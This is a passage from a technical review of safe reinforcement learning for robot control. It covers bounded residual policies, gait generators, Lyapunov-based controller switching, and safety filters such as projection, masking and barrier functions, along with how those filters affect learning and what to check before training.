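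This guarantee depends on several assumptions about the robot. In the equation, the arm carries out every velocity command instantly, but a real arm lags and may overshoot. The base controller also needs an accurate target position. If its measurement is off by b, the guaranteed range grows to r_max/k + b. The designer must also distinguish between a limit on each axis and a limit on all three combined. When k is 1 per second, a limit of 1 centimetre per second on each axis allows the tool to sit √3, or about 1.7, centimetres from the target in a diagonal direction.

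Exploration noise counts as part of r. Johannink and colleagues' algorithm adds noise to the policy's output, so a limit on the policy alone would not cover what the robot receives. *Elastra* (2026), a simulation framework that demonstrates residuals on two frozen controllers, passes the agent's random output through a hyperbolic tangent, which keeps it between −1 and 1. Multiplying the result by r_max then keeps the residual within the limit, however large the noise.

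A speed limit on the base controller can also break the guarantee unnoticed. Suppose the software caps the base controller at 0.5 centimetres per second but lets the agent command up to 1 centimetre per second. At any distance from the target, the agent can then push the tool outwards faster than the base controller pulls it back, so the tool can drift away indefinitely. To preserve the guarantee, the base controller must have a higher speed limit than the agent's residual.

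The calculation covers position but not force. If the plug jams against the rim of a socket, the distance stops shrinking however hard the base controller pulls, and the forces depend on how the lower-level controller reacts. There must also be nothing within a centimetre of the target that the robot could damage. If the target moves, for example along a path, the base controller must include the target's velocity in its command, or the tool will trail behind by an additional distance.

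Within these assumptions, one number describes both the danger and the benefit. To correct a socket position that is wrong by b, the residual has to hold the tool a distance b from the base controller's target, which requires

$$r_{\max} \ge k\,b$$

With k = 1 per second, a residual limit of 1 millimetre per second would be enough to correct the 1-millimetre errors in the connector study. If the socket could be a centimetre off, the limit would have to be ten times as high, which would also let the agent push a correctly aimed plug a centimetre off. Raising k doesn't help, because it reduces the error the residual can correct as well as the error it can introduce. Designers therefore have to estimate their base controller's error before setting the limit. Some methods start with a small residual and enlarge it during training.

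### Starting near zero

An untrained neural network outputs arbitrary numbers, so even a limited residual would at first make a good controller worse. Silver and colleagues avoid this by initializing the last layer of the policy network to zero. The residual then starts at zero in every state, and the combined policy initially performs exactly as well as the base controller, apart from exploration noise.

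A policy that works at the start won't keep working if the agent's value estimate is poor. The algorithms these groups use change the policy to favor actions with a higher estimated value, Q(s, a). At first this estimate comes from a random network, so it is close to meaningless, and following it would ruin the working policy. Silver and colleagues therefore hold the residual at zero and train only the value estimate until its prediction error falls below a threshold.

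In Silver and colleagues' results, success rates still fell below those of the base controller early in training, then recovered and overtook every alternative. A stricter threshold made this dip smaller without much effect on total training time, but they kept the looser one so that they could discuss the problem. On a real arm, the dip would be the most dangerous part of training, since the robot would behave worse than it did before training began. A longer warm-up looks like a sensible precaution because it adds little to the total training time.

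Yoneda, Schaff and colleagues (2021), in *Grasp and Motion Planning for Dexterous Manipulation for the Real Robot Challenge*, used both precautions in a competition in which a three-fingered robot had to move a cube to given positions. They held the residual at zero for the first million simulated time steps while they trained the value estimate on the base controller's performance. They also started the policy with a small random spread around zero, and described the choice of starting values as extremely important.

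The residual, trained only in simulation, had mixed results on the real robot. Adding it to a force controller that also planned its motions nearly halved the average penalty for lifting the cube to a fixed height, from 13,559 to 7,167, but made no difference for sliding it along the ground. Adding it to a simple force controller increased the average penalty for lifting from 28,817 to 36,405. Each average comes from ten attempts that varied a great deal, so the individual comparisons are weak, but the overall pattern suggests that residuals work better on top of good controllers.

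Researchers have since applied the idea to other machines. *Residual MPC* (2025) adds a residual to a humanoid robot's model-predictive controller, which repeatedly uses a model of the robot to plan a short way ahead. Its rewards don't specify where or when to put down the feet, in order to test how well the planner can guide training by itself. According to *Res-HIL* (2026), much of the later work corrects policies learned from demonstrations rather than correcting hand-written controllers.

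Using residuals to correct motor torques has caused problems on arms with many joints. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) builds on an earlier system in which a safety filter checked the agent's torque corrections. On such arms, the filter's activation rate reached about 70 per cent. In the later system, the agent adjusts the controller's parameters instead, so it has fewer numbers to choose and the permitted choices are easier to describe mathematically.

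### Setting the parameters of a controller

Walking is the clearest example of what an agent can do with a controller's parameters. A robot's legs repeat roughly the same cycle, and engineers can specify its shape without knowing the exact stride that will keep the robot upright.

Iscen, Caluwaerts and colleagues (2019), in *Policies Modulating Trajectory Generators*, gave a four-legged robot called Minitaur a program that produces such a cycle. For each leg, it calculates how far to swing and how far to extend:

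$$\text{swing} = C + a\cos\tau, \qquad \text{extension} = h + A\sin\tau + \theta\cos\tau$$

Here τ is the leg's position in its cycle. At every time step, the agent chooses the amplitude a, which sets the stride length, the walking height h, and the frequency f, which sets how fast τ advances. The engineers fix the other constants and the order in which the legs move. That order determines whether the robot walks or bounds.

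The generator gets no feedback from the robot and couldn't produce stable forward walking by itself, but a very simple policy that adjusted it was enough. The policy used a table of 77 weights to compute all its outputs from seven inputs: four readings of the body's tilt and rotation, the desired speed, and two numbers giving the point in the cycle. In simulation, the best configurations learned to walk at a commanded speed in fewer than 1,000 attempts. Policies without the generator also learned to walk, but couldn't fully keep up when the commanded speed changed.

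Iscen and colleagues then ran the finished policies on the real robot. Every policy for walking at up to 0.4 metres a second worked. At up to twice that speed, the robot mostly completed its runs, but its feet sometimes slipped. They had trained the policies only in simulation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the generator would protect a robot that learns on hardware.

There is reason to doubt that it would. Besides the three parameters, their agent outputs eight corrections, which the program adds directly to the leg positions. The design therefore mixes parameters with a residual, and the residual can override the programmed gait. For a bounding gait, the team supplied a crude generator that only swung the front and back legs in alternation and made the robot fall at once when run alone. The most stable policies moved by jumping, and their corrections overrode much of the supplied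 gait. This succeeded in getting the robot to move, but it would have been a failure if someone had chosen the gait to protect the robot's legs.

An agent that sets only parameters cannot do this. *How does the structure embedded in learning policy affect learning quadruped locomotion?* (2020) includes one such agent, which adjusts the timing and shape of a planned foot path while a fixed program calculates the path. In *A Trainable CPG Framework for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), a single policy controls a gait generator by setting step length, step height, direction and the difference in step length between left and right. It follows commands to move forwards, move sideways and turn in five gaits. *Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) gives the learned part a larger role by having one network generate both the waveform of the gait and the weights of a second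 network that reacts to feedback.

An agent that sets only the controller's parameters can't leave the family of motions the designer wrote. Whether that makes it safe depends on the family. Rana and colleagues warn that giving the agent access to a controller's internals weakens any guarantees the controller came with, because engineers test a controller at particular settings. The designer therefore has to find a range in which every combination of settings is acceptable.

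The agent's freedom to change settings at every step is a further problem, and stiffness is a good example. Many robot arms use impedance control, which makes the hand behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to a reference point. The force at rest is the stiffness K times the distance x from that point, and the spring stores an energy of

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2} K x^2$$

Suppose the hand is 2 centimetres from the reference point and the agent raises the stiffness from 200 to 800 newtons per metre. The energy stored in the spring jumps from 0.04 to 0.16 joules before the hand moves. If the agent then lets the spring contract and lowers the stiffness near the middle, it can do the same on the other side and add energy with every swing. The arm would be stable at either stiffness if the agent held it constant, but rapid changes can make the arm shake more and more. A designer who lets an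 agent set the stiffness should therefore limit how fast it can change as well as its range.

Learned stiffness is attractive because a robot can be firm while it moves through the air and soft when it touches something. In *A Comparison of Action Spaces for Learning Manipulation Tasks*, Varin, Grossman and Kuindersma (2019) trace the idea to earlier groups, one of which had an agent learn stiffness and damping around a precomputed motion. In their own experiments, Varin and colleagues kept the stiffness fixed and had the agent move the reference point. Their results therefore address which level of the controller an agent should act on, but not whether learning stiffness helps.

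One study compared four action spaces in simulation on a seven-joint arm that had to insert a peg, hammer in a nail and push a block without toppling it. The agent set motor torques, target joint angles without compensation for the arm's own dynamics, target joint angles with that compensation, or the reference point of an impedance controller. It learned fastest with the impedance controller in all six combinations of task and algorithm. With Soft Actor-Critic, learning to hammer took 12,000 time steps with the impedance controller and 145,000 with torques. On the pushing task, the agent needed 180,000 steps with the impedance controller, but had not succeeded after 5 million with torques.

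Varin and colleagues attribute much of this to geometry. The reward depends on where the hand is, and an agent that moves the hand directly doesn't have to discover which joint angles put it there. The spring also keeps contact gentle, whereas the torque agents moved aggressively and seemed to collide with their surroundings uncontrollably. If anything, the comparison favored torque control, since gravity was switched off or compensated for in the simulation. The results support DLR's choice to design templates in which the agent acts on the end-effector's pose rather than on the joints.

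The spring can also provide a safety limit. If the software keeps the reference point within 2 centimetres of the hand and the stiffness is 500 newtons per metre, the spring pushes with at most 10 newtons, whatever the agent does. Fast impacts can exceed this because the moving arm has momentum.

Letting the agent adjust the controller's parameters is the best choice when a person knows the form of a good motion or response but not the right values, and when every setting in some range is acceptable. This approach suits gaits, pressing and wiping better than tasks where the shape of the motion must change as the robot learns.

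### Switching among safe controllers

An agent can have even less freedom and still learn something useful. In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Perkins and Barto (2002) give the agent a short list of finished controllers and let it decide only which one runs next. They choose the controllers so that the system reaches its goal even if the agent picks at random.

The proof uses a Lyapunov function, which assigns to every state a number, L(s), that is positive everywhere outside the goal set T. Friction provides a familiar example: a rolling ball keeps losing energy, so one can predict that it will stop without knowing where. Perkins and Barto require that, from every state outside T, every controller on the list either brings the system into T or lowers L by at least some fixed amount Δ:

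$$s' \in T \quad\text{or}\quad L(s) - L(s') \ge \Delta$$

Then the system reaches T within L(s)/Δ steps, rounded up. Otherwise L would have fallen to zero or below by that time, but L is positive outside T. Because L falls at every step on the way, the system never enters a state where L is higher than it was at the start. The argument doesn't depend on learning, so it holds for any learning algorithm and from the first trial.

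They tried this on a simulated pendulum with a motor at its pivot. The task was to swing the pendulum upright and bring it nearly to rest, with a motor that had less than a quarter of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. It therefore had to swing back and forth and gain energy. In their units, the pendulum's energy is

$$M = 1 + \cos\vartheta + \tfrac{1}{2}\dot{\vartheta}^2$$

where ϑ is the angle from upright, and a pendulum balanced at the top has M = 2. A torque u changes the energy at the rate of u times the angular velocity, so pushing in the direction of motion always adds energy. Perkins and Barto wrote two controllers that do this, one at full strength and one at half, with a small adjustment near positions where the torque could balance gravity. With L = 2 − M, both lower L by at least a fixed amount every second, which was the length of one action.

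They then compared agents with four different lists of controllers. Each agent trained 25 separate times for 20,000 trials, with a test after every trial and a time limit of 900 seconds:

| Controllers on the list | Reached goal in first 10 tests | Longest test | Average time in last 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two that always add energy | 100% | 35 s | 21.0 s |
| The same two, plus constant torque either way | 96% | Over 900 s | 19.8 s |
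| Constant torque either way | 82% | Over 900 s | 19.5 s |
| Constant torque either way, plus a balancing controller | 50% | Over 900 s | 18.7 s |

The agent with only the two energy-adding controllers never failed in training or in tests. The agent in the second row could also choose other controllers, and some of its tests ran out of time. Including good controllers therefore doesn't guarantee success if the agent can also choose bad ones.

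The last column shows how much the guarantee slowed the agent. After training, the safest agent took about 12 per cent longer than the fastest. Perkins and Barto trace the difference to the moments when the pendulum reverses. It moves slowly then and gains little energy, so it is faster to brake hard and drive it back the other way. Braking briefly removes energy, which the safe list rules out. The fastest agent could also keep using the motor up to the top, while the other three had to let the pendulum coast once it had enough energy.

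A separate proof for each controller would not have been enough. If two controllers each bring a robot arm safely to rest, but at different places, the arm may never come to rest when the agent keeps alternating between them. For some pairs of stable controllers, fast switching can even make the motion grow. The guarantee holds because every controller on the list lowers the same function L. It is weaker in systems with random disturbances, which under suitable conditions still reach the goal with probability 1, but not by any fixed deadline.

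Later researchers have used Lyapunov functions for other kinds of safety. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses them to limit the expected total cost of an agent's behaviour. Because this limit applies to an average, it suits battery use or wear better than collisions.

Switching between controllers makes sense when designers can name a quantity that should always decrease, have several controllers that reduce it, and know the machine well enough to prove that they do. Perkins and Barto have in mind tasks such as bringing a system to a target, holding it there or following a path, and concede that a suitable quantity may be hard to find. Contact with objects of unknown friction makes this harder.

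DLR's transition distance measures how far the robot is from the next phase, somewhat like a Lyapunov function, but the template doesn't require it to decrease. An agent can carry the thermos towards the mug and away again until the episode ends, without breaking a constraint. If every action had to reduce the distance by a fixed amount, even a random agent would reach the mug, but no agent could back away to realign the thermos.

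## Enforcing the limits at each time step

A limit protects the robot only if the software applies it to every action, including the random ones at the start of training. A program called a safety filter does this by checking each action the agent proposes and replacing any that would break a limit.

One example can illustrate every kind of filter. A tool at 0.58 metres is moving along one axis towards a shelf and must not go past 0.60 metres. The agent can propose any step from −0.05 to +0.05 metres, and it proposes +0.05. Without a filter, the tool would end up at 0.63 metres, inside the shelf.

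### Safe now and safe later

If the agent sets the tool's acceleration instead of its position, the tool can be inside the limit but moving too fast to stop before crossing it. Suppose the tool is moving towards the shelf at 0.5 metres a second and has 0.02 metres left in which to stop. If the motors can brake at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 0.5² / (2 × 2), or about 0.06 metres. The highest speed from which it could stop within 0.02 metres is 0.28 metres a second.

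*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) distinguishes the actions that satisfy a constraint now from the smaller set that also allow it to hold at all later times. A filter should enforce the smaller set. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a survey of methods with hard guarantees, bases its proof on the same idea. Its filter accepts an action only if every state the action might lead to is within the limits and offers at least one acceptable action for the next step. A robot that starts in such a state can then stay within the limits for the whole episode.

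This proof needs a model of the robot. The model can be much simpler than the real machine, but it has to cover everything the machine might do, including under disturbances, and the sensors have to be accurate to within a known error. Calculating the full set of safe states also takes a lot of computation. According to Krasowski and colleagues, one of the most general methods, Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs reachability analysis, becomes infeasible beyond four state dimensions. An arm with seven joints has fourteen, an angle and a speed for each joint. DLR's template avoids this calculation by limiting poses and leaving the motion to a lower-level controller, so it guarantees only the requested pose.

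### Clipping and masking

Clipping replaces a number outside a fixed range with the nearest end of the range:

$$\tilde a = \min(\max(a,\ a_{\min}),\ a_{\max})$$

Here a is the proposed action and ã the executed one. Clipping a to a fixed range needs no model, and guarantees only that the command stays within that range. This is enough to cap a residual or a speed, but it doesn't protect the shelf, because a step of +0.05 is within the range and would still move the tool to 0.63. Protecting the shelf requires an upper limit of 0.60 − x on the step, where x is the tool's position. This assumes a model in which a commanded step of 0.02 metres moves the tool by 0.02 metres.

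Masking suits agents that choose from a list. The software removes the forbidden actions before the agent chooses and rescales the probabilities of the others:

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \varphi(s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}$$

where φ is 1 for an action that passes the safety check in state s and 0 for any other. Suppose the agent chooses among steps of −0.05, −0.02, 0, +0.02 and +0.05 with probabilities of 10, 20, 20, 20 and 30 per cent. At 0.58, the mask removes +0.05, and dividing by 0.7 raises the others to about 14, 29, 29 and 29 per cent. The guarantee is as good as the check, which needs a model that can classify every action on the list. An algorithm that estimates future reward from the best next action must also ignore the masked ones.

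Masking never corrects the agent's actions, so there are no corrections for the agent to misinterpret. However, the list of possible actions grows quickly with the number of inputs. With five levels per input, the list has 125 entries for the three inputs of DLR's template and would have 15,625 for six. A shorter list makes the motion coarser. Krasowski and colleagues mention a driving study in which masking reached the goal less often than a continuous method, possibly because the masked agent had only three actions.

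### Projection

Projection keeps the actions continuous and executes the permitted action closest to the proposal:

$$\tilde a = \arg\min_{\hat a}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat a - a \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(s, \hat a) \le 0$$

The function g describes the permitted actions in state s. In the example, the closest permitted step is +0.02, so the tool stops at 0.60. For a single flat limit, nᵀâ ≤ b with n of length 1, the solution is short enough to write down:

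$$\tilde a = a - \max(0,\ n^{\top} a - b)\, n$$

This removes only the part of the motion that would cross the limit, so a tool that pushes diagonally into the shelf slides along it. With several limits, the software must solve an optimization problem at every step. Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors sometimes left this problem without a solution, so this kind of filter needs a fallback, such as a controller that stops the robot.

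Projection needs a model of which actions are permitted in the current state. If the permitted set satisfies the conditions of Krasowski and colleagues' proof, their guarantee applies to the filter. The set should also be convex (without dents or holes), because otherwise two permitted actions may be equally close to the proposed action.

DLR's project function corrects the pose instead of the action, which Padalkar and colleagues call conceptually equivalent to masking for continuous actions. It doesn't need the constraint's derivative, so a designer can write any procedure that returns a permitted pose, even if the constraint has corners or changes abruptly 0.3 metres from the mug. But simple pose projection doesn't account for upcoming limits. In the example, an agent that acts ten times a second would bring the tool to the shelf at 0.2 metres a second and then require it to stop instantly,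 so a real arm would probably overshoot.

The closest permitted action is not always the best one. If an obstacle blocks the way forward, the closest action may be to stop, although stepping sideways would earn more reward. Gros and colleagues show that an agent trained to estimate the value of actions can lose performance in this way. They recommend choosing the permitted action with the highest estimated value. *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (2026) agrees that this is better in theory but notes that finding that action is generally a nonconvex problem, which is hard to solve reliably within a time step. It proposes still choosing the closest permitted action, but measuring distance with weights that depend on the state.

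### Barrier functions

A control barrier function slows the robot down before it reaches the limit. The designer chooses a function h that is positive inside the limits and zero at the edge, and restricts how fast it may fall. For the shelf, take

$$h(x) = 0.60 - x, \qquad h(x_{\text{next}}) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\, h(x)$$

When the tool is at 0.58, h is 0.02, so it must be at least 0.01 after the step. The tool can therefore move no further than 0.59, and the filter cuts the proposed +0.05 to +0.01. If the agent keeps pushing, the tool goes to 0.595, then 0.5975, and gets ever closer to 0.60 without reaching it.

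Krasowski and colleagues give the rule for continuous time. It applies to robots whose motion has the form ṡ = m(s) + b(s)a, so that the action enters linearly:

$$\nabla h(s) \cdot \bigl(m(s) + b(s)\,\tilde a\bigr) \ge -\alpha(h(s))$$

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The survey omits the minus sign, which would force the robot to keep moving away from the limit. Because the action enters the rule linearly, finding the closest action that obeys it is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. If h starts at or above zero and the robot can always obey the rule, h never becomes negative.

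The model therefore has to predict how an action changes h, and the designer has to find a suitable h. When the agent sets accelerations, h = 0.60 − x does not work, because an acceleration has no immediate effect on position. For a tool moving towards the shelf, the designer could subtract the braking distance and use h = 0.60 − x − v²/4, where v is the tool's speed. Finding such a function is harder for a whole arm, and harder still among moving obstacles. A predictive filter avoids the need for one. At each step, it searches for a sequence of actions that starts near the proposed action and ends in a state where the robot can stay safe indefinitely. If it finds none, it continues with the last sequence it found.

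Approaching the limit gradually also helps with some model errors. Suppose the tool always moves 20 per cent further than commanded. With projection, it lands at 0.604, past the limit. With the barrier rule, it lands at 0.592 and never crosses the limit, because each step covers only 60 per cent of the remaining gap.

A steady drift has the opposite effect. If something pushes the tool 1 millimetre towards the shelf at every step and the agent does too, h follows

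$$h_{\text{next}} = \tfrac{1}{2} h - 0.001$$

and settles at −0.002. The tool ends up 2 millimetres past the limit, compared with 1 millimetre under projection, because the barrier rule also lets it come back slowly. A designer who knows the largest possible drift can fix this by adding it to the right side of the rule.

Some recent filters learn h from data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) trains a neural network to rate the safety of states, predicts the next state with a physics simulator, and approximates the rating as a linear function of the action so that a formula can compute the projection. The method needs a simulator that can supply derivatives, and a mismatch can make the filter correct actions in an inconsistent direction. The designer does not have to find h by hand, but any guarantee then depends on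 the accuracy of the network's ratings.

### Moving along the constraint surface

The tangent-space method, ATACOM, gives the agent a different set of actions, all of which are safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, a 2022 paper, adapted it to mobile robots and arms, and Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, worked out the theory. They write each limit as k(s) ≤ 0 and add a slack variable μ, which measures the room left:

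$$k(s) + \mu = 0, \qquad \mu \ge 0$$

For the shelf, k is x − 0.60 and μ is 0.02. The pairs of x and μ that satisfy the equation form a line. With more dimensions, they form a curved surface, called the constraint manifold. At each point, the software calculates the directions that run along the surface, its tangent space, and the agent's action selects a motion in those directions. A direction v lies in the tangent space if

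$$J v = 0, \qquad J = \left[\ \frac{\partial k}{\partial s}\quad I\ \right]$$

where I is the identity matrix. Motion along the surface keeps the equation true, but it could still make μ negative. Liu and colleagues therefore give μ its own equation of motion. A simple choice is for μ to change at a rate of μw, where w is a number that the software derives from the agent's action. Since x + μ stays constant, the tool's speed is

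$$\dot x = -\mu w$$

With w = −1 per second, the tool moves at 0.02 metres a second at position 0.58 and 0.01 at position 0.59. It slows down as it does under a barrier function, but each value of w has a different result. In this simple version, a tool close to the shelf also retreats slowly unless the agent chooses a large w.

The method needs a constraint with a continuous derivative and a known model in which the action enters linearly. The calculation fails at sharp corners, where the constraint surface has no single tangent. Padalkar and colleagues say this restricts the 2022 version but not their templates. Liu and colleagues reply, in effect, that a smooth function such as a neural network can approximate most constraints that robots need. That is probably true, but the guarantee then applies to the approximation rather than to the original constraint. If disturbances have a known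 bound, so do the constraint violations, though they may not be zero. The theory also assumes that the constraint already accounts for factors such as braking distance.

The method needs neither a fallback controller nor an optimization at every step. Liu and colleagues used it to continue training a policy on a real robot playing air hockey. Earlier versions had only run fully trained policies on hardware. The experiment gives stronger evidence than a simulation would that the method can handle fast motion and contact, at least when engineers know the robot's dynamics well.

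### How a correction hides information

Projection and barrier functions keep the tool away from the shelf, but they can make it harder for the agent to learn. The table shows the step the robot executes at 0.58 for five proposals. The last two columns show the results of rescaling, which scales the whole range of proposals to fit the permitted range.

| Proposed | Projection | Barrier rule | Rescaled to ±0.02 | Rescaled to −0.05 … +0.02 |
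|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05 | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.020 | +0.020 |
| +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.004 | −0.008 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.015 |
| −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.020 | −0.050 |

Under projection, every proposal above +0.02 takes the tool to 0.60 and earns the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. The agent improves its policy by following the slope of its value estimate, Q(s, a), and that slope is zero between +0.02 and +0.05. Under the barrier rule, which is more cautious, aliasing begins at +0.01, so more proposals have the same effect.

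This does no harm if stopping at 0.60 is best. But suppose the best step is +0.01 and the agent's proposals are centred on +0.05, with random noise of standard deviation 0.01. Only about one proposal in 700 falls below +0.02, so the robot almost always makes exactly the same move. The noise then adds almost no exploration, and the agent has little chance of finding the better step. At a corner where two limits meet, a whole region of proposals can lead to a single action, leaving the agent with no slope to follow in either direction.

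In a two-dimensional simulation by Padalkar, a robot had to pass through a narrow gap by correcting a motion learned from demonstrations. Hand-made filters prevented all wall collisions and constraint violations, but the robot still often got stuck at the gap. Padalkar attributes this to inefficient exploration, and the experiment doesn't isolate aliasing as the cause.

### Restoring the signal

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

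$$r' = r - w\,\lVert a - \tilde a \rVert^2$$

The designer chooses the weight w. If +0.05 metres corresponds to 1 on the usual scale from −1 to 1, the permitted +0.02 metres corresponds to 0.4. With w = 1, the penalty is then 0.36 for a proposal of +0.05 metres and 0.04 for one of +0.03 metres, so the agent can now distinguish between them. Unlike an ordinary penalty for hitting the shelf, this one applies to the proposal, while the filter keeps the tool off the shelf.

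But the penalty also changes the agent's objective. If the best route runs close to obstacles, too large a penalty weight will keep the robot off that route. Markgraf and colleagues tried four weights from 0.1 to 2 and found that the larger ones could badly reduce performance on a pendulum.

Differentiating through the projection sounds more exact. The designer treats the filter as the last layer of the policy, and training calculates how a change in the proposal would change the executed action. For one flat limit, Gros and colleagues' correction multiplies the policy's gradient by

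$$M = I - n n^{\top}$$

This matrix leaves motion along the shelf unchanged and removes motion towards it. In the one-dimensional example, M is zero for every proposal above +0.02. Differentiating through the filter therefore gives the right gradient for the filtered policy, but it does not restore the missing signal, because the gradient for those proposals is exactly zero. If an agent instead has to learn the filter's effect from experience, errors in its value estimate may leave some slope.

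Markgraf and colleagues compared the two arrangements on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilizing a quadrotor, steering a point around obstacles, and managing a building's energy use. With TD3, whose value estimate depends on the action, the agents that differentiated through the filter did slightly better on the pendulum and clearly worse on the other three tasks, where several training runs failed to converge. With A2C, which estimates only the value of states, the two arrangements are mathematically identical and gave the same results.

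Differentiation became competitive once Markgraf and colleagues added a term for the distance between the proposed and executed actions, which they tried in two forms. A direct penalty on each action pulls the policy only as far as the edge of the permitted set. A second value estimate, trained to predict all future corrections, can pull it inside. The second form did better on the pendulum, quadrotor and energy tasks, where good performance and safety mostly coincide. The direct penalty did better among obstacles, where the best route runs along the edge. In each task, at least one of the two matched or beat the simple reward penalty. But they took 3 to 12 times as long to compute, which is a lot of extra computation given that they sometimes brought no gain.

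Rescaling avoids aliasing altogether. Krasowski and colleagues use the formula

$$\tilde a = (a - a_{\min})\,\frac{\tilde a_{\max} - \tilde a_{\min}}{a_{\max} - a_{\min}} + \tilde a_{\min}$$

for each component of the action, where the limits with a tilde are those of the permitted range. Different proposals always have different results, as long as the permitted range is wider than a point. However, the formula works only if the permitted set is a box, and Krasowski and colleagues also require the box to have the same centre as the original range. The table shows why this matters. With a common centre, the tool can retreat from the shelf by only 0.02 metres at a time, although −0.05 would be perfectly safe. Without one, a proposal of zero moves the tool back by 0.015. The agent can learn to allow for this if it observes the tool's position, but the same output now means different things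 in different places.

In Krasowski and colleagues' tests on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, rescaling worked well on the pendulum but had mixed results on the quadrotor. Replacing each unsafe proposal with a random safe action, a simpler method than any of these, did best on average across five learning algorithms. All the filtered agents stayed safe, while the unfiltered ones broke limits even after they had finished learning. Adding a penalty for corrections improved the results further. These are small stabilization tasks, and a random replacement action would make a real arm jerk, so the ranking may not carry over to manipulation. The benefit of the penalty looks more dependable, because Markgraf and colleagues also found it in most of their tasks and cite consistent results from experiments on real quadrotors.

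For a robot arm, a sensible first choice is therefore an ordinary projection with a small penalty on the correction. DLR's reward already does something similar by deducting for large actions. The deduction depends on the agent's inputs rather than the resulting pose, so it also distinguishes between proposals that the template would treat alike. For example, a push of 0.6 into the table loses less reward than a push of 1. Unlike a penalty on the correction, however, the deduction also favours smaller actions among those already within the limits.

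### Which action to store

Krasowski and colleagues compare four ways the training program can record the event when the filter changes +0.05 to +0.02. The next state is 0.60 in all four.

| Record | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | +0.05 | As received |
| Proposed, with penalty | +0.05 | Reduced for the correction |
| Executed | +0.02 | As received |
| Both | One record for each | Reduced for +0.05 only |

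If the memory stores only the executed action, it never contains a step above +0.02 from this position, so no data trains the value estimate for larger steps. The network still outputs an estimate for +0.05. If that estimate is too high, the policy will drift towards +0.05, the filter will cut the step to +0.02, and the new record will again be about +0.02, so the error can persist indefinitely.

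Storing the proposed action avoids this, provided the filter counts as part of the environment. From the agent's point of view, +0.05 is then simply an action that moves the tool to 0.60. Residual agents store their own output for the same reason. If T is again the probability of moving from one state to another and Φ is the filter, the agent learns in a world with

$$T_{\text{filtered}}(s, a, s') = T(s,\ \Phi(s,a),\ s')$$

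If the filter is treated as part of the environment, any standard algorithm can train without modification, so Padalkar and colleagues could use both Soft Actor-Critic and Truncated Quantile Critics with the same template. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same whether the filter belongs to the environment or to the policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) argues that this value can be as high as without a filter if the filter is permissive enough.

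If the filter is part of the policy, the value estimate should use executed actions throughout, so the program must also filter the next action whenever it calculates a training target. Mixing the two conventions causes errors, for example when the program stores executed actions but then estimates the value of unfiltered ones.

The best default is to store the proposed action with a penalty, which gave the highest rewards and the fewest corrections in Krasowski and colleagues' tests. An algorithm that can learn from old data may also store the executed action as a second record. That record is still accurate with the filter active, because a projection leaves +0.02 unchanged, but any penalty on the action's size must be recalculated for it. Algorithms that need data from the current policy, such as PPO, should not learn from executed actions. Krasowski and colleagues found that doing so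 particularly harmed PPO when the filter replaced actions instead of projecting them.

With a control template, the program stores the agent's three inputs rather than the executed pose. The choice is even easier here than without a template, because the pose is a different kind of object from the inputs.

Treating the filter as part of the environment works only if the filter's behaviour depends on things the agent observes. A template also tracks its current phase, and near a threshold the same pose might belong to either of two phases. If the same input then has different effects, the agent needs to observe the phase.

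The filter also has to stay the same during training. If a designer raises the limit from 0.60 to 0.65, a proposed step of +0.05 from 0.58 leads to 0.63, and the old record that it leads to 0.60 becomes false. The record of the executed step, +0.02, remains true. This is a good reason to log both actions, as *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* proposes, even if the agent trains on only one.

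## Testing the template before training

A template limits the pose it requests from the arm, but damage depends on where the arm actually goes and what is there. The limit prevents harm only if five other conditions hold, and an engineer can test each of them before an agent sends its first command.

| What must be true | Sign in the logs when it is false | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Objects are where the software places them | Contact force where the map shows free space | Shift the assumed object position |
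| The arm follows the requested pose | A gap between requested and measured pose that grows with speed | Drive each input to its extremes |
| The limits cover every part that could hit something | Joint torques jump while the tool is in free space | Drive the inputs to their extremes from several arm postures |
| The software has identified the right phase | The phase flips back and forth, or the requested pose jumps | Force phase changes at bad moments |
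| The limits rule out the actual harm | Spills or damage although no limit was broken | Run a random agent with realistic contents |

All five kinds of problem have appeared in published experiments, though mostly with safety filters rather than control templates. The pairing of signs with tests is inferred from how templates work.

### How each assumption fails

A wrong object position is the hardest failure to notice, because the software uses that same position to calculate distances. The logs can show a safe gap while the thermos is touching the mug. DLR's pouring agent relied on the mug being in a fixed, known position and calculated the thermos's pose from the arm's joint angles, so a thermos that slipped in the gripper would not have shown up in the logs either.

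Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, measured in simulation how an outdated map affects a safety filter. One version of their filter received the obstacle's true position at the start of each episode and never updated it. In one group of tasks with a stationary obstacle, this filter cut the share of episodes with a collision from 95 to 9 per cent. When obstacles moved, the share was 90.5 per cent with the filter and 90 per cent without it, because the filter still enforced its limit around the obstacle's starting position. A version that updated the positions at every step had collisions in 30.5 per cent of episodes.

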